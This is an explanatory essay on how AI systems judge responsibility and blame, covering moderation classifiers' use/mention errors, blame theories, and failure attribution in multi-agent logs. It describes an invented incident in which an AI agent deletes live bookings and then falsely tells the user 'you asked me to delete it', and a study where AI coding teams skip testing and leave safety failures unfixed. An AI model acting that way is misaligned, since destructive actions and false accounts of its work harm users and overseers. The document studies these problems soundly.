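Platforms and AI companies need harm judgments on far more text than anyone could analyse in this way, so they use moderation classifiers, which label a text as harmful or acceptable. A classifier that relies on vocabulary will have trouble with three sentences like these:

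- "You're worthless." (abuse)
- "My husband keeps telling me I'm worthless." (a victim's report)
- "Nobody should call a woman worthless." (a rebuttal)

Only the first writer is insulting someone. Philosophers say that the first writer uses the insult and the other two mention it. To tell these apart, the classifier has to distinguish the person who wrote the message from the person who said the words in it.

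Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested several models on hateful or false statements and on replies that rebutted them. They asked each model whether the text used or merely mentioned the bad language, and separately whether it was hate speech or misinformation. GPT-4, the best overall, made these errors:

| Question | Rebuttals it got wrong | Original statements it got wrong |
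|---|---|---|
| Does this text use or mention hateful language? | 20% | 4% |
| Is this text hate speech? | 9% | 20% |
| Does this text use or mention misinformation? | 23% | 4% |
| Is this text misinformation? | 10% | 8% |

GPT-4 wrongly judged the rebuttal harmful 16% of the time when it had mistaken a mention for a use, compared with 5% when it had recognised the mention. Even after making that mistake, it still reached the right verdict in most cases. If errors about agent and patient roles behave similarly, there will be far fewer wrong verdicts than role errors. The first mistake might not cause the second, though, because a confusing text could produce both independently.

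A second experiment gives better evidence of a causal link. Gligorić and colleagues added an explanation of the distinction to the prompt, with some examples and an instruction to think step by step. GPT-4 then flagged 1.6% of the rebuttals as hate speech, down from 8.9%, while the share of real hate speech it caught fell only from 80% to 78%. Part of the improvement may come from a clearer rule rather than better reading, because the new prompt stated that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful.

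GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of the misinformation rebuttals that contained quotation marks and 10% of those that didn't, even though quotation marks should make such errors less likely. Gligorić and colleagues suggest this is because people quote word for word when the language is especially bad.

The problem was not limited to GPT-4, which is now an old model. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Amazon. All five flagged too many rebuttals and reclaimed slurs, and missed too much hate speech that avoided obvious words. Both kinds of error could come from relying on certain words, which would lead a service to flag harmless texts that contain them and pass harmful texts that don't.

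Another way to test for this is to reword a text without changing its meaning. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) did this with guard models, which screen what goes into or comes out of an AI system. Paraphrasing changed fewer than 1% of clearly safe verdicts but between 36% and 75% of clearly unsafe ones, depending on the model. The paraphrases kept who did what to whom, so these changes must have come from the wording.

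### Tests that keep the words the same

The best way to test whether a classifier relies on particular words is to give it two texts that contain the same harmful word but have different correct labels. Yadav and Bhardwaj built such pairs in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, for *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026). One sentence in a pair means "she was called [slur]" and the other means "calling a woman [slur] is wrong". They trained five simple classifiers and gave credit for a pair only if both labels were right.

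On the 72 pairs with slurs, the best classifier got 93% of the sentences right but only 82% of the pairs. When the test also included sexist remarks without slurs and harmless remarks about women, the strongest classifier flagged 32% of the rebuttals and missed 25% of the slurs. A leading large language model got everything right, but it had already seen the test's design, so its score is weak evidence of how such models do on unfamiliar texts.

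In their answer key, Yadav and Bhardwaj label "she was called [slur]" as misogynistic, although a witness or a friend of the victim could easily write the same sentence. Even the large language model marked two of the sentence patterns as borderline because they reported a slur without condemning it. A classifier trained on these labels might therefore learn to flag victims' reports.

There seems to be no published test that swaps the victim and the perpetrator in a text and checks whether a moderation classifier responds correctly. "Ann threatened Ben" and "Ben threatened Ann" both report a threat, so a classifier should usually give them the same label, and testers would have to ask who the victim was. "He hit me" and "I hit him" would reveal more, because a platform might want to offer help to the first writer and check whether the second was boasting.

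The closest studies test parts of how models attribute harm. *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (2026) reports on four commercial models used to detect abuse in 475 posts. The results suggest that the models need stronger evidence to recognise a male victim when his partner is a woman. A model could correctly identify who hit whom and still rate the violence as less serious because the victim was a man, so the results don't necessarily show a mistake about roles.

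*Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) tested whether models could distinguish battles between armed groups from attacks on civilians in reports from Nigeria and Cameroon. Google's small Gemma 3 4B labelled 18% of the Cameroonian battles as attacks on civilians but never made the opposite mistake. A version of Llama that the researchers had trained on African conflict reports made each mistake less than 1% of the time. Gemma may have misidentified who was under attack, or it may have been biased toward the more serious label.

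Muki and Owolabi also edited the reports. Replacing one armed actor with another, such as the police with an unidentified group, did not clearly change the labels more often than neutral edits. Adding the word "unprovoked" to Nigerian reports changed 21% of the labels, compared with 4% for neutral edits. An unprovoked attack on armed fighters is still not an attack on civilians, so most of these changes were probably mistakes.

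Models can do much better when someone asks them about roles directly. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026) examines posts asking for technical help, some written by victims of abuse and others by people apparently planning it. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 definitions, rules and examples, and asked it which kind of person had written each post. On 100 human-labelled posts, it achieved an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms. The posts weren't matched pairs that differed only in the writer's role, so their vocabulary may have helped the model. For example, "How do I find a tracker on my car?" and "How do I hide a tracker on her car?" use different verbs as well as coming from people in different roles.

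A moderation system could identify who did what to whom before it judges harm, but current systems don't necessarily keep that information. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu that summarises each post and compares it with earlier cases. The summary has fields for quoted evidence, the main claim, the topic, the subtopic and the type of expression, but no separate field for who did what to whom. That information is kept only if it appears in the quotations or the main claim.

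## Responsibility and blame

A party can cause a harm without being responsible for it, and can be responsible for it without deserving much blame. Suppose a driver's brakes fail without warning and the car injures a cyclist. The driver caused the injury but could not have foreseen or prevented it, so most people would not hold them responsible. Now suppose another driver injures a cyclist while speeding to get a dying passenger to hospital. This driver is responsible for the injury, but many people would blame them less than someone who was speeding for fun.

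The dying passenger is a justification, a reason to think the act was acceptable in the circumstances. An excuse, such as ignorance or a threat, is a reason not to have expected better of the person. Both can reduce blame without changing the facts about cause and harm.

### From an event to blame

In *The Attribution of Blame* (1985), the psychologist Kelly Shaver described the questions people consider before blaming someone. As *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* summarizes the model, people first decide whether the event was caused by a human action or by something impersonal, such as a storm. They then consider whether the person foresaw the outcome, intended it and acted freely. A justification or an excuse can still lower the blame.

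Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe proposed a "path model" in 2014, in which the later questions depend on whether the person acted intentionally:

1. People notice that something bad has happened.
2. They decide whether someone caused it. If nobody did, there is nobody to blame.
3. They decide whether that person brought it about intentionally.
4. If it was intentional, they look at the person's reasons, which may justify it.
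5. If it was unintentional, they look at whether the person had a duty to prevent it and was able to.

If Ann pours coffee over Ben's laptop on purpose, people want to know why, because she may have had a good reason, such as a battery fire. If she knocks the cup over by accident, her reasons don't matter, and people want to know whether she should have kept it away from the laptop. New information can change which kind of case people think it is. For example, Ben may think the spill was an accident until he learns that Ann had been angry with him all morning.

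Both theories describe how people judge, and people may judge badly. A reviewer can still use the theories as a list of facts to look for.

### Blame in the database incident

In the invented database incident, the subagent meant to delete the records at the address it had found. But neither it nor anyone else meant to delete the live bookings, so the loss was unintentional. Under the path model, the next questions are about prevention.

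| Party | Duty to prevent the loss | Ability to prevent it | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes, to label the file correctly | Yes, by checking the label | Some, for a careless slip |
| AI agent | Probably, since it handed on a destructive job | Yes, by asking for a check of the address | Some, if an AI system can bear blame |
| Subagent | Unclear, since its task was only to find the address and delete the records | Perhaps, if the records looked live | Little, since it trusted a label |
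| User | Hardly any | Only by doubting a file they had never seen | Almost none |

Other reviewers might fill in the table differently, and small details could change it. For example, if the subagent had read bookings for the following week before deleting them, it would have had a good reason to stop.

A reviewer who believed the AI agent's false reply, "you asked me to delete it", would take the wrong branch of the path model. The loss would look intentional, so the reviewer would ask about the user's reasons and might never ask about prevention.

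### A formula for blameworthiness

Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner gave a formal definition of blameworthiness in 2018. Let *a* be what a party did and *a*′ something else it could have done. The party's degree of blameworthiness for a loss, compared with that alternative, is:

*b* = max(0, *P*(loss if *a*) − *P*(loss if *a*′)) × (*N* − max(0, *c*(*a*′) − *c*(*a*))) / *N*

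*P* is the probability the party assigned to the loss before it acted, and *c* is the cost of each option to the party. *N* is a number larger than any of the costs. The larger *N* is, the less a costly alternative excuses the party, and when *N* is very large the cost hardly matters. If there are several alternatives, the party's blameworthiness is the highest value of *b* among them.

Suppose the AI agent put the chance of hitting live data at 2%, and thought that asking the user to confirm the address would lower it to 0.5%. If asking has a cost of 5 and *N* is 100, *b* is 0.015 × 0.95, or about 0.014. If the agent had seen that file give a wrong address before, it might put the chance at 40% and think that asking would still lower it to 0.5%. Then *b* is 0.395 × 0.95, or about 0.38, even though the delete command and the lost bookings are the same in both cases.

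An engineer who never doubted the label gets a score near zero, which seems too generous if a careful engineer would have doubted it. A reviewer can instead score the engineer on the beliefs they should have had. For an AI agent, even the actual beliefs are hard to establish, because a log records what the agent received but not how likely it thought a mistake was.

The score also doesn't depend on luck. Two engineers who have the same beliefs when they each mislabel a file get the same score, even if one file sits unused for years and the other leads to the loss of a database. People tend to blame the second engineer more.

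These theories define "responsibility" and "blame" differently. For Shaver, people have to find someone responsible before they can blame them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead treat blameworthiness as one part of moral responsibility, along with causation and intention. Chockler and Halpern use "blame" to mean the degree of causal responsibility that a party should have expected its act to have.

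### Whether an AI system can bear blame

Many philosophers think that blame makes sense only for someone who can understand that an act was wrong and answer for it. In 2004, Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap", which arises when the makers and operators of a machine that learns cannot predict what it will do. Holding them responsible can then seem unfair, but the machine can't be held responsible either. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody can properly punish an autonomous weapon, because it cannot suffer.

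On this view, the AI agent and the subagent do not belong in the last column of the table. Their share of the blame does not automatically pass to someone else, since the engineer's slip is not made worse by the fact that a subagent can't be blamed for trusting it. A reviewer can look for other people who failed to prevent the loss, such as a manager who gave an AI agent access to live data without requiring confirmation. But if everyone took reasonable care, perhaps nobody deserves much blame, even if the loss was serious.

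On the other side, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that an artificial agent can be accountable for a moral wrong even if it has no mental states and isn't responsible in the full sense. People can respond by modifying or disconnecting it. Some philosophers also compare AI systems with companies, which people blame and courts fine even though companies have no feelings. On this view, the AI agent is at fault for failing to ask for a check, and retraining it or limiting its access is a fitting response.

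The dispute matters little for preventing another loss, because people on both sides would want the AI agent to ask before it deletes anything. It matters more for deciding who apologizes and who pays. A company might welcome the idea that its AI agent is to blame if that takes attention away from its managers.

Asking an LLM judge "who is to blame?" leaves it to take a side in this dispute, and its answer may not show that it has done so. A clearer question is which parties had a duty to check the address and could have done so. People can then decide what follows for an AI system.

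### Wording and blame

People's judgments of blame depend partly on how someone describes the event. Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky tested this in 2010 with accidents such as a restaurant fire that starts when a woman's napkin touches a candle. Some participants read an agentive description ("she ignited the napkin"), and others read a non-agentive one ("the napkin ignited"). Those who read the agentive version blamed the woman more and wanted her to pay more for the damage. The wording also affected judgments of the "wardrobe malfunction" at the 2004 Super Bowl, even when participants watched a video of it.

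"Lisa was approached by Dan" and "Dan approached Lisa" describe the same event with the same agent and patient, but the choice of grammatical subject can also affect blame. In 2016, Laura Niemi and Liane Young had people read accounts of assaults in which either the victim or the perpetrator was the subject of most sentences. Participants blamed the victim less when the perpetrator was usually the subject. In *The Impact of the #MeToo Movement on Language at Court*, Langen (2022) applied this finding to opinions from 51 US appellate courts, measuring victim-blaming language partly by how often a judge made the victim the grammatical subject. She found no clear change attributable to the movement, though it may have slightly sped up a change already under way.

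Non-agentive wording, such as "cleanup complete", is common in records of AI agents' work. If models react to such wording as people do, an LLM judge might blame a subagent less after reading "the bookings disappeared" than after reading "the subagent deleted the bookings".

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Contextual StereoSet*, tested whether active and passive wording affects models, though not whether it affects blame. In one of their stories, a character sees someone break into a car, and four models had to predict what the character would do next:

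| Wording of the break-in | Character goes to the police |
|---|---|
| Active | 76.8% |
| Passive, naming the agent in a "by" phrase | 80.6% |
| Passive, no agent named | 75.8% |
| Passive with "get" | 77.5% |

Basu and Chakraborty suggest that naming the agent makes the crime seem more serious. But the active version also has an agent, "someone", and its figure is only one point higher than for the passive with no agent. Some models may show larger effects than the averages do, since GPT-3.5 predicted a visit to the police 13 points less often when the sentence was passive. In a hiring story, the models chose the most popular of three candidates between 83% and 87.5% of the time, whatever the wording.

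These results don't conflict with Fausey and Boroditsky's, because predicting whether a witness will go to the police is a different task from blaming the thief. The wording also differed. Fausey and Boroditsky compared "she ignited the napkin" with "the napkin ignited", which is not a passive and doesn't imply that anyone ignited it. A closer test would give models both versions of the restaurant story and ask how much the woman should pay.

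### Models' judgments compared with people's

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, from October 2026, is the broadest test of how models judge responsibility and blame. It tests 32 models on 7,639 questions in English and Chinese. Some questions use stories designed to vary what each character knew, intended and could control, and the others use conflicts that people had described on Reddit. The model must rate one character's responsibility or blame as high, medium, low or none.

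Two experts in social psychology answered the questions, and the researchers kept only the 87% on which the experts agreed. GPT-5-mini did best on responsibility, matching the experts 57% of the time, and Grok-4.3 did best on blame, matching them 60% of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have scored about 41% on responsibility and 31% on blame. The closed models in the test were mostly smaller, cheaper ones, so the leading models of 2026 may do better.

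An answer of "medium" where the experts chose "high" counts as wrong, even if the model ranks the characters in the right order. The researchers therefore also compared rankings, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree and 0 when they are unrelated. Most models ranked characters better by blame than by responsibility, but chose the exact level less accurately for blame than for responsibility.

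The models agreed less with the experts on stories about chains of command. In one story, a general orders a strike on an abandoned building and lets a platoon leader choose between two. The platoon leader picks the one where he knows workers are cleaning, and a soldier who also knows about them carries out the order. The general doesn't know the workers are there. For responsibility, GPT-5-mini's ranking correlated with the experts' at 0.65 in ordinary stories but 0.30 in chains of command, and Grok-4.3's correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.32. The drop was smaller for blame. The experts also agreed with each other less often on the chain-of-command stories, so those stories may simply be harder.

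The database incident has a similar structure, with a user, an AI agent and a subagent in place of the general, the platoon leader and the soldier. It also resembles cases in which a character could not have foreseen the outcome, where some models did badly. GPT-5-mini matched the experts' level of blame in only 36% of those cases, against 60% when the character could have foreseen the outcome. Grok-4.3 scored about 60% on both, so not every model has this weakness. The two groups of stories also differ in other ways, which may explain part of GPT-5-mini's gap.

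Telling models what to consider did not help much. Average accuracy was 40.5% when models answered directly and 41.9% when the prompt told them to consider intention, freedom, foresight, control and duty. Asking them to reason step by step gave 43.1%, and asking them to review their first answer gave 40.3%.

The researchers also tested whether these factors influence the verdict inside the model. In five small models (1 to 8 billion parameters), they trained classifiers to detect from hidden-unit activity whether, for example, a character had acted intentionally. They then edited the activity to strengthen or weaken that signal just before the model answered. Strengthening the signal for intention or duty tended to raise the judgment of responsibility or blame, and weakening it tended to lower the judgment. This happened in all five models when the researchers edited certain middle and later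 layers, and the effect was larger than that of random edits of the same size.

This is some of the best evidence that models' verdicts depend on information that should matter to blame, and not only on words that tend to occur in stories about guilty people. But it concerns intention and duty, not who did what to whom. The signal for control, or the ability to prevent the outcome, rarely had a reliable effect, although control is central to the path model's account of blame for accidents. In this study, "intention" referred only to the act, so a character who deliberately did something counted as acting intentionally even if the harm was an accident. By that definition, the subagent in the database incident acted intentionally.

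### Holding someone responsible without acting on it

A model can agree with people about responsibility and still draw a different conclusion from it. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, gave 12 models stories about two patients who need the same kidney. Patient B has drunk heavily, smoked, taken drugs or eaten badly, and patient A has not. They compared 19 configurations with people in an earlier study, counting versions with and without a reasoning stage separately.

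On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated patient B's responsibility for the behavior at 4.42, and the models rated it at 4.43. Models that reasoned before answering also came close to people's ratings of patient B's responsibility for the disease and for missing out on the kidney, while the other models gave lower ratings. Turning on reasoning raised the ratings in five of the seven models that allowed it, so the difference is not only due to comparing different models.

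When the question was whether missing out was patient B's "fault", both kinds of model gave clearly lower ratings than people did. They differed even more over who should get the kidney:

| | Gives the kidney to patient A |
|---|---|
| People | 67.6% |
| Models without reasoning | 24.7% |
| Models with reasoning | 9.4% |

Most models preferred to choose at random. In most of the written reasoning the researchers examined from these cases, the model acknowledged that patient B was responsible but set this aside for fairness. Many people would defend that choice, so the gap between a model's responsibility ratings and its recommendations isn't necessarily an error. But someone who checks only the ratings could be wrong about what the model will recommend.

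Models also lowered their ratings sharply when patient B had no access to information about the risks, while people's ratings hardly changed. Wrong advice from either a person or an AI agent had about the same effect as no information. A model that judged the database incident this way would probably be lenient toward the subagent, because it had relied on a wrong label.

### The same failure under another name

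Judgments of blame can also be unfair if they depend on who someone is. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, wrote stories in which a person succeeds or fails, and varied the person's name, gender, race, religion and nationality. The model had to explain the outcome by effort, ability, the difficulty of the task or luck. Raj and colleagues then calculated:

*d* = (*p*(effort) + *p*(ability)) − (*p*(difficulty) + *p*(luck))

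Each *p* is the probability that the model gives to an explanation. *d* is positive when the model favors explanations within the person and negative when it favors circumstances. If a model gives effort 0.4, ability 0.3, difficulty 0.2 and luck 0.1 for one student's failed exam, *d* is 0.4. A very different *d* for another student with the same result would suggest that the student's name or group affected the model's explanation.

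The three main models that Raj and colleagues tested, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, explained the same outcomes differently for different groups. The researchers conclude that marginalized groups get less credit for success and more blame for failure, but some of their results fit this poorly. In stories with only one person, the models gave more internal explanations, which attribute an outcome to something about the person, for Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women than for men from the same groups. Models also tended to give internal explanations for the failures of French, German and Japanese people.

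The measure is also an imperfect guide to blame, because it adds effort and ability together. People may blame a student who failed for lack of effort, since the student could have done better, but lack of ability is closer to an excuse, since the student perhaps could not have. A model could switch from one explanation to the other, changing how blameworthy the student seems, without changing *d*.

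A bias of this kind would produce wrong verdicts even if the model got every role right. If an LLM judge treats the engineer's slip as carelessness when the engineer has one name and as bad luck when the engineer has another, checking whether the judge correctly identified who labelled the file won't reveal the problem. A company could test for the bias by giving the judge the same transcript with different names.

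### Diffusion of responsibility in teams of AI agents

Responsibility affects what AI agents do when they share a job, as well as how models judge other parties' conduct. In 1968, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané found that people were less likely to help in an emergency when they believed that others had noticed it too. They called this diffusion of responsibility.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in AI agents. They gave the same programming tasks to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't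 do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each would cost $108,000, which is over the $100,000 limit. The agents therefore had to choose how much safety to give up.

In the other main task, they built a program to recommend news articles, which had to attract readers while avoiding misinformation. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task and the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation in the second. Teams scored lower than single AI agents in both, but the gap varied widely:

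| Model | Sepsis: team's shortfall in points | News: team's shortfall in points |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A company therefore can't predict how a team of AI agents will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the team's results on another task.

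On the sepsis task, teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. Teams that did discover this were less likely to try to fix it. Some AI agents said fixing it was someone else's job, while others argued that it didn't need fixing or said nothing. If each coder looks after only one part of the program, nobody may check the whole. But staying within an assigned task is often sensible, because a coder that rewrites other coders' work can also do damage.

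Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Having AI agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.
- A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, but not reliably across models.
- Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not close the gap. Neither did telling coders to report concerns to the manager.
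- Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped a lot on the sepsis task with some models but less consistently with others.
- A document in which the manager set out the safety requirements helped modestly.
- The safety lead and the document together worked best. They brought most teams close to the level of a single AI agent, though Opus 4.6 was still 8 points short on the news task.

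Appointing a safety lead gives one AI agent both the duty and the ability that matter in the path model. It should also make later review easier, because the transcript shows which agent was supposed to check the whole program. Giving the duty to all eight coders did not have the same effect on behavior, perhaps because each could still expect another to act.

The evidence that diffusion of responsibility explains the gap between single AI agents and teams is good for the sepsis task and weak for the news task. On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across the five models. The gap fell to 4 points after the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it, so those three behaviors accounted for 84% of the gap. On the news task they accounted for only 16%, which could have been chance. No ordinary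 Mythos Preview team discovered the misinformation problem, yet those teams scored almost as well as a single agent.

Even the 84% does not measure cause and effect. The researchers assigned the team structures at random but only observed who tested and fixed the program, so some other difference between the runs could have affected both that behavior and the score.

They also used an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to find these behaviors in the transcripts. The judge had access to the outcome of each run, so it might have inferred from a bad result that a particular agent was at fault. To guard against this, they required it to quote the transcript for every behavior it marked. If the judge confused one coder with another, the results would usually have changed little, because the analysis counted only whether any AI agent in the team had shown the behavior.

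AI agents that share a job may also differ from people in how they divide the blame. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI agents running on Llama 3.3 make risky choices together and then split the credit or blame. Like people, the agents claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, but the difference was less than half as large as it is in people.

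## Finding the responsible party in an AI agent's log

After an AI agent's job fails, a reviewer often has little evidence besides the transcript. Failure attribution means finding the party and the step that made the job fail. The standard test of it is Who&When, Zhang and colleagues' collection of logs from 127 systems. Later studies have raised the scores on this test and disputed its rule for deciding who is responsible.

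### The decisive error

For a log τ, let *Z*(τ) be 1 if the job failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose party *i* made a mistake at step *t*. Now imagine a corrected log, τ′, in which everything before step *t* stays the same, party *i* does the right thing at step *t*, and the later steps change to fit. Then:

Δ(*i*, *t*) = 1 if *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ′) = 0, and otherwise Δ(*i*, *t*) = 0

A mistake with Δ = 1 is a "decisive error", because correcting it would have turned failure into success. This is the but-for test applied to one step of a log. If there are several decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues hold the earliest one responsible:

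responsible party and step = the pair (*i*, *t*) with the smallest *t* among those with Δ(*i*, *t*) = 1

In this invented log, a teacher asks a team of AI agents what a museum trip for 30 pupils will cost. A child's ticket is $8 and a coach is $300, so the right answer is $540.

| Step | Party | What it did | Would correcting it save the job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asked for the price of a child's ticket and of a coach | No mistake to correct |
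| 2 | Searcher | Reported the adult ticket price, $12 | Yes |
| 3 | Searcher | Reported the right coach price but misspelled the company's name | No |
| 4 | Calculator | Worked out 30 × $12 + $300 = $660 | No mistake to correct |
| 5 | Checker | Approved $660 without opening the museum's page | Yes |

Steps 2 and 5 are both decisive errors, but step 2 came first, so the searcher is responsible. The calculator produced the wrong total but made no mistake, since it did the right calculation with the wrong price.

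The answer depends on how the later steps change. Zhang and colleagues say that these steps are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes even the misspelling at step 3 decisive, because if it were corrected, the checker would also catch the wrong price at step 5. A more sensible reading is that later parties respond to the correction but otherwise behave as they did before.

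### The first results

Of the 184 failures in Who&When, 126 come from teams of AI agents that a program assembled, one team for each question. Their logs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team that people designed, and their logs have up to 130 steps. The teams were given general research questions that required searching the web, reading files or doing calculations.

Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the responsible party and step. They had to follow each AI agent's reasoning and sometimes visit the websites it had used, for example to check whether a page lacked information or the agent had missed it. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. They discussed these until they agreed, so the answer key has a single answer even where an expert had doubts.

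Zhang and colleagues then tested GPT-4o with three ways of reading a log:

- **All at once.** The model reads the whole log and names a party and a step.
- **Step by step.** The model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search.** The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

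| Reading method | Right party | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

These figures are averages over both kinds of team, and over trials with and without access to the right answer to the original question. The best results, 53.5% for finding the responsible party and 14.2% for finding the step, come from different methods. Reading the whole log at once was the best method for finding the party, but it was worse than random guessing at finding the step.

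Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the amount of text the model reads. The model needs to see what every party did to judge any one of them, but a long text makes it harder to pick out a single step. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the right steps.

However, the model was often close. When it read each Magentic-One log all at once, its answer was within five steps of the correct one 43% of the time. That could save a human reviewer some work, although five steps either way covers most of a short log. With all three methods, the model most often named Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the responsible party, and so did the experts. The combined results could therefore show a company which part of its system needs work, even though the model often gets individual cases wrong.

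### Better models and added structure

Newer models have improved on these scores, but changes to the method have helped more. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, add causal structure in four stages:

1. A model lists every step that looks like a mistake, however minor.
2. It draws arrows between steps. An earlier step gets an arrow to a later one only if the later step would not have happened without it and if it was enough to bring the later step about.
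3. Using these arrows, the model names a first suspect.
4. A second model follows the arrows forwards and backwards from the suspect. At each step it imagines how the job would have ended if everything up to that point had been correct, and it looks for the correction that brings the outcome closest to the right answer.

Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, trained a very small model, with under 10 million parameters, to give each party and step a suspicion score. The model handles the steps before and after a given step separately, because the earlier ones help show whether the step was a mistake and the later ones show its effects. A large language model can then use the scores as hints.

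The next table counts all 184 logs equally, so GPT-4o's figure is a little higher than its average above.

| Model | Method | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All at once | about 10% |
| GPT-5 | All at once | 12% |
| GPT-5 | Step by step | 23% |
| GPT-5 | DCFA | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | All at once | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | All at once, with ASCon's hints | 43% |

Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 while keeping the same reading method added about 2 points, and replacing it with DeepSeek-V4-Pro added about 12. Changing the method while keeping the same model added more, with DCFA adding 28 points for GPT-5 and ASCon's hints adding 21 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The hints also raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy on the responsible party from 59% to 67%. With DCFA, the fairly small model Qwen3-Coder-30B found the right step in 30% of the logs, more than the 27% GPT-5 reached with the best of the other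 methods that Wang and colleagues tried. These tests don't include the leading models of late 2026, which may do better without help.

It is less clear that the causal structure itself helps. Jiang and colleagues replaced ASCon's links, which simply follow the order of events, with dependencies inferred by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This gave no consistent benefit, and accuracy at identifying the right step fell by about 6 points for both coding and mathematics logs. Part of DCFA's gain may come from making the model compare a list of candidates before it chooses one, whether or not the causal links between them are correct. DCFA also uses the right answer to the original question, which a reviewer of a real failure may not have. When GPT-4o read short logs step by step, having that answer raised its accuracy from 15% to 26%.

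ASCon's accuracy also varied widely between tests. On logs like those it was trained on, it found the right party 81% of the time and the right step 63% of the time, compared with 46% and 20% on Who&When, with no further training. A company that buys such a tool should therefore test it on its own logs.

### What each party received

Some failures are hard to attribute because the log leaves out information a reviewer needs. Who&When records what each AI agent produced, but not the exact instructions and history it received. If the software had shortened the planner's message in the museum log, so that the searcher saw only "find the ticket price", the searcher's report of $12 would have been a reasonable answer to a vague request. But a log of outputs alone would look the same, so a reviewer would still blame the searcher.

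*Seeing the Whole Elephant* estimates that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When can't be reliably attributed from outputs alone. The study provides 220 new failures with complete logs, which include each party's input, its tools and the design of the system. It also provides working copies of the systems, so that a reviewer can run them again. An AI agent that could look things up in these logs got the following results:

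| What it had | Right party | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Complete log | 66% | 30% |
| Complete log and the ability to re-run the system | 67% | 33% |

In the last condition, the AI agent picked some suspect steps, re-ran the system from each and checked whether a change would have made a difference. This is the closest to a direct test for a decisive error, but it improved accuracy by only 3 points for the step and less than 1 for the party, much less than having a complete log did. This is possibly because language models don't behave the same way every time, so a single re-run can succeed or fail by luck.

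Mistakes near the start were especially hard to find in the Magentic-One logs. Accuracy was 8% when the decisive step came in the first third of a log, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last third. An early mistake, such as a bad plan, may have no visible effect until much later, while a late one often leaves an error message or a contradiction close by. For the other two systems, accuracy was about the same throughout. A reviewer who uses a model on logs like Magentic-One's has reason to be suspicious if the model finds nothing wrong with the plan.

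### Problems with blaming the earliest error

The Who&When answer key doesn't consistently follow its own definition. Under the formula, the agent that made the earliest decisive error is responsible. But under the written guidelines, if several agents made mistakes, the experts had to choose the one whose mistake was "most serious". In the museum log, an expert could reasonably decide that approving a total without checking it was worse than copying the wrong price, and a model that applied the formula perfectly would then be marked wrong.

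The guidelines also told the experts to pick someone even if no AI agent had made an obvious mistake, and the models got the same instruction, so every log was bound to have a culprit. Du and Chen's judges could answer "NONE" but never did, so a reviewer who wants to know whether anyone was at fault should ask that separately first.

A different problem arises when mistakes combine. Suppose the searcher had also reported the coach price as $350, which makes the total $710. Correcting only the ticket price gives $590, and correcting only the coach price gives $660. Both totals are still wrong, so neither mistake is decisive and nobody is responsible under the formula.

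Wang and colleagues changed the definition so that, if no single correction is enough, the blame falls on the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. Here that is the wrong ticket price, since correcting it leaves the total off by $50 instead of $120. Their example is a Who&When log in which three AI agents had to find a missing character in a piece of code. One agent found only some of the definitions it needed at step 8, a second passed them on unchecked at step 9, and a third made up a solution at step 12. DCFA attributes the failure to the third agent, because correcting either earlier step would have helped but wouldn't have fully solved the problem.

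The revised rule always gives an answer, but only one. According to *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), most attribution methods still assume a single cause, while real failures often have several that interact.

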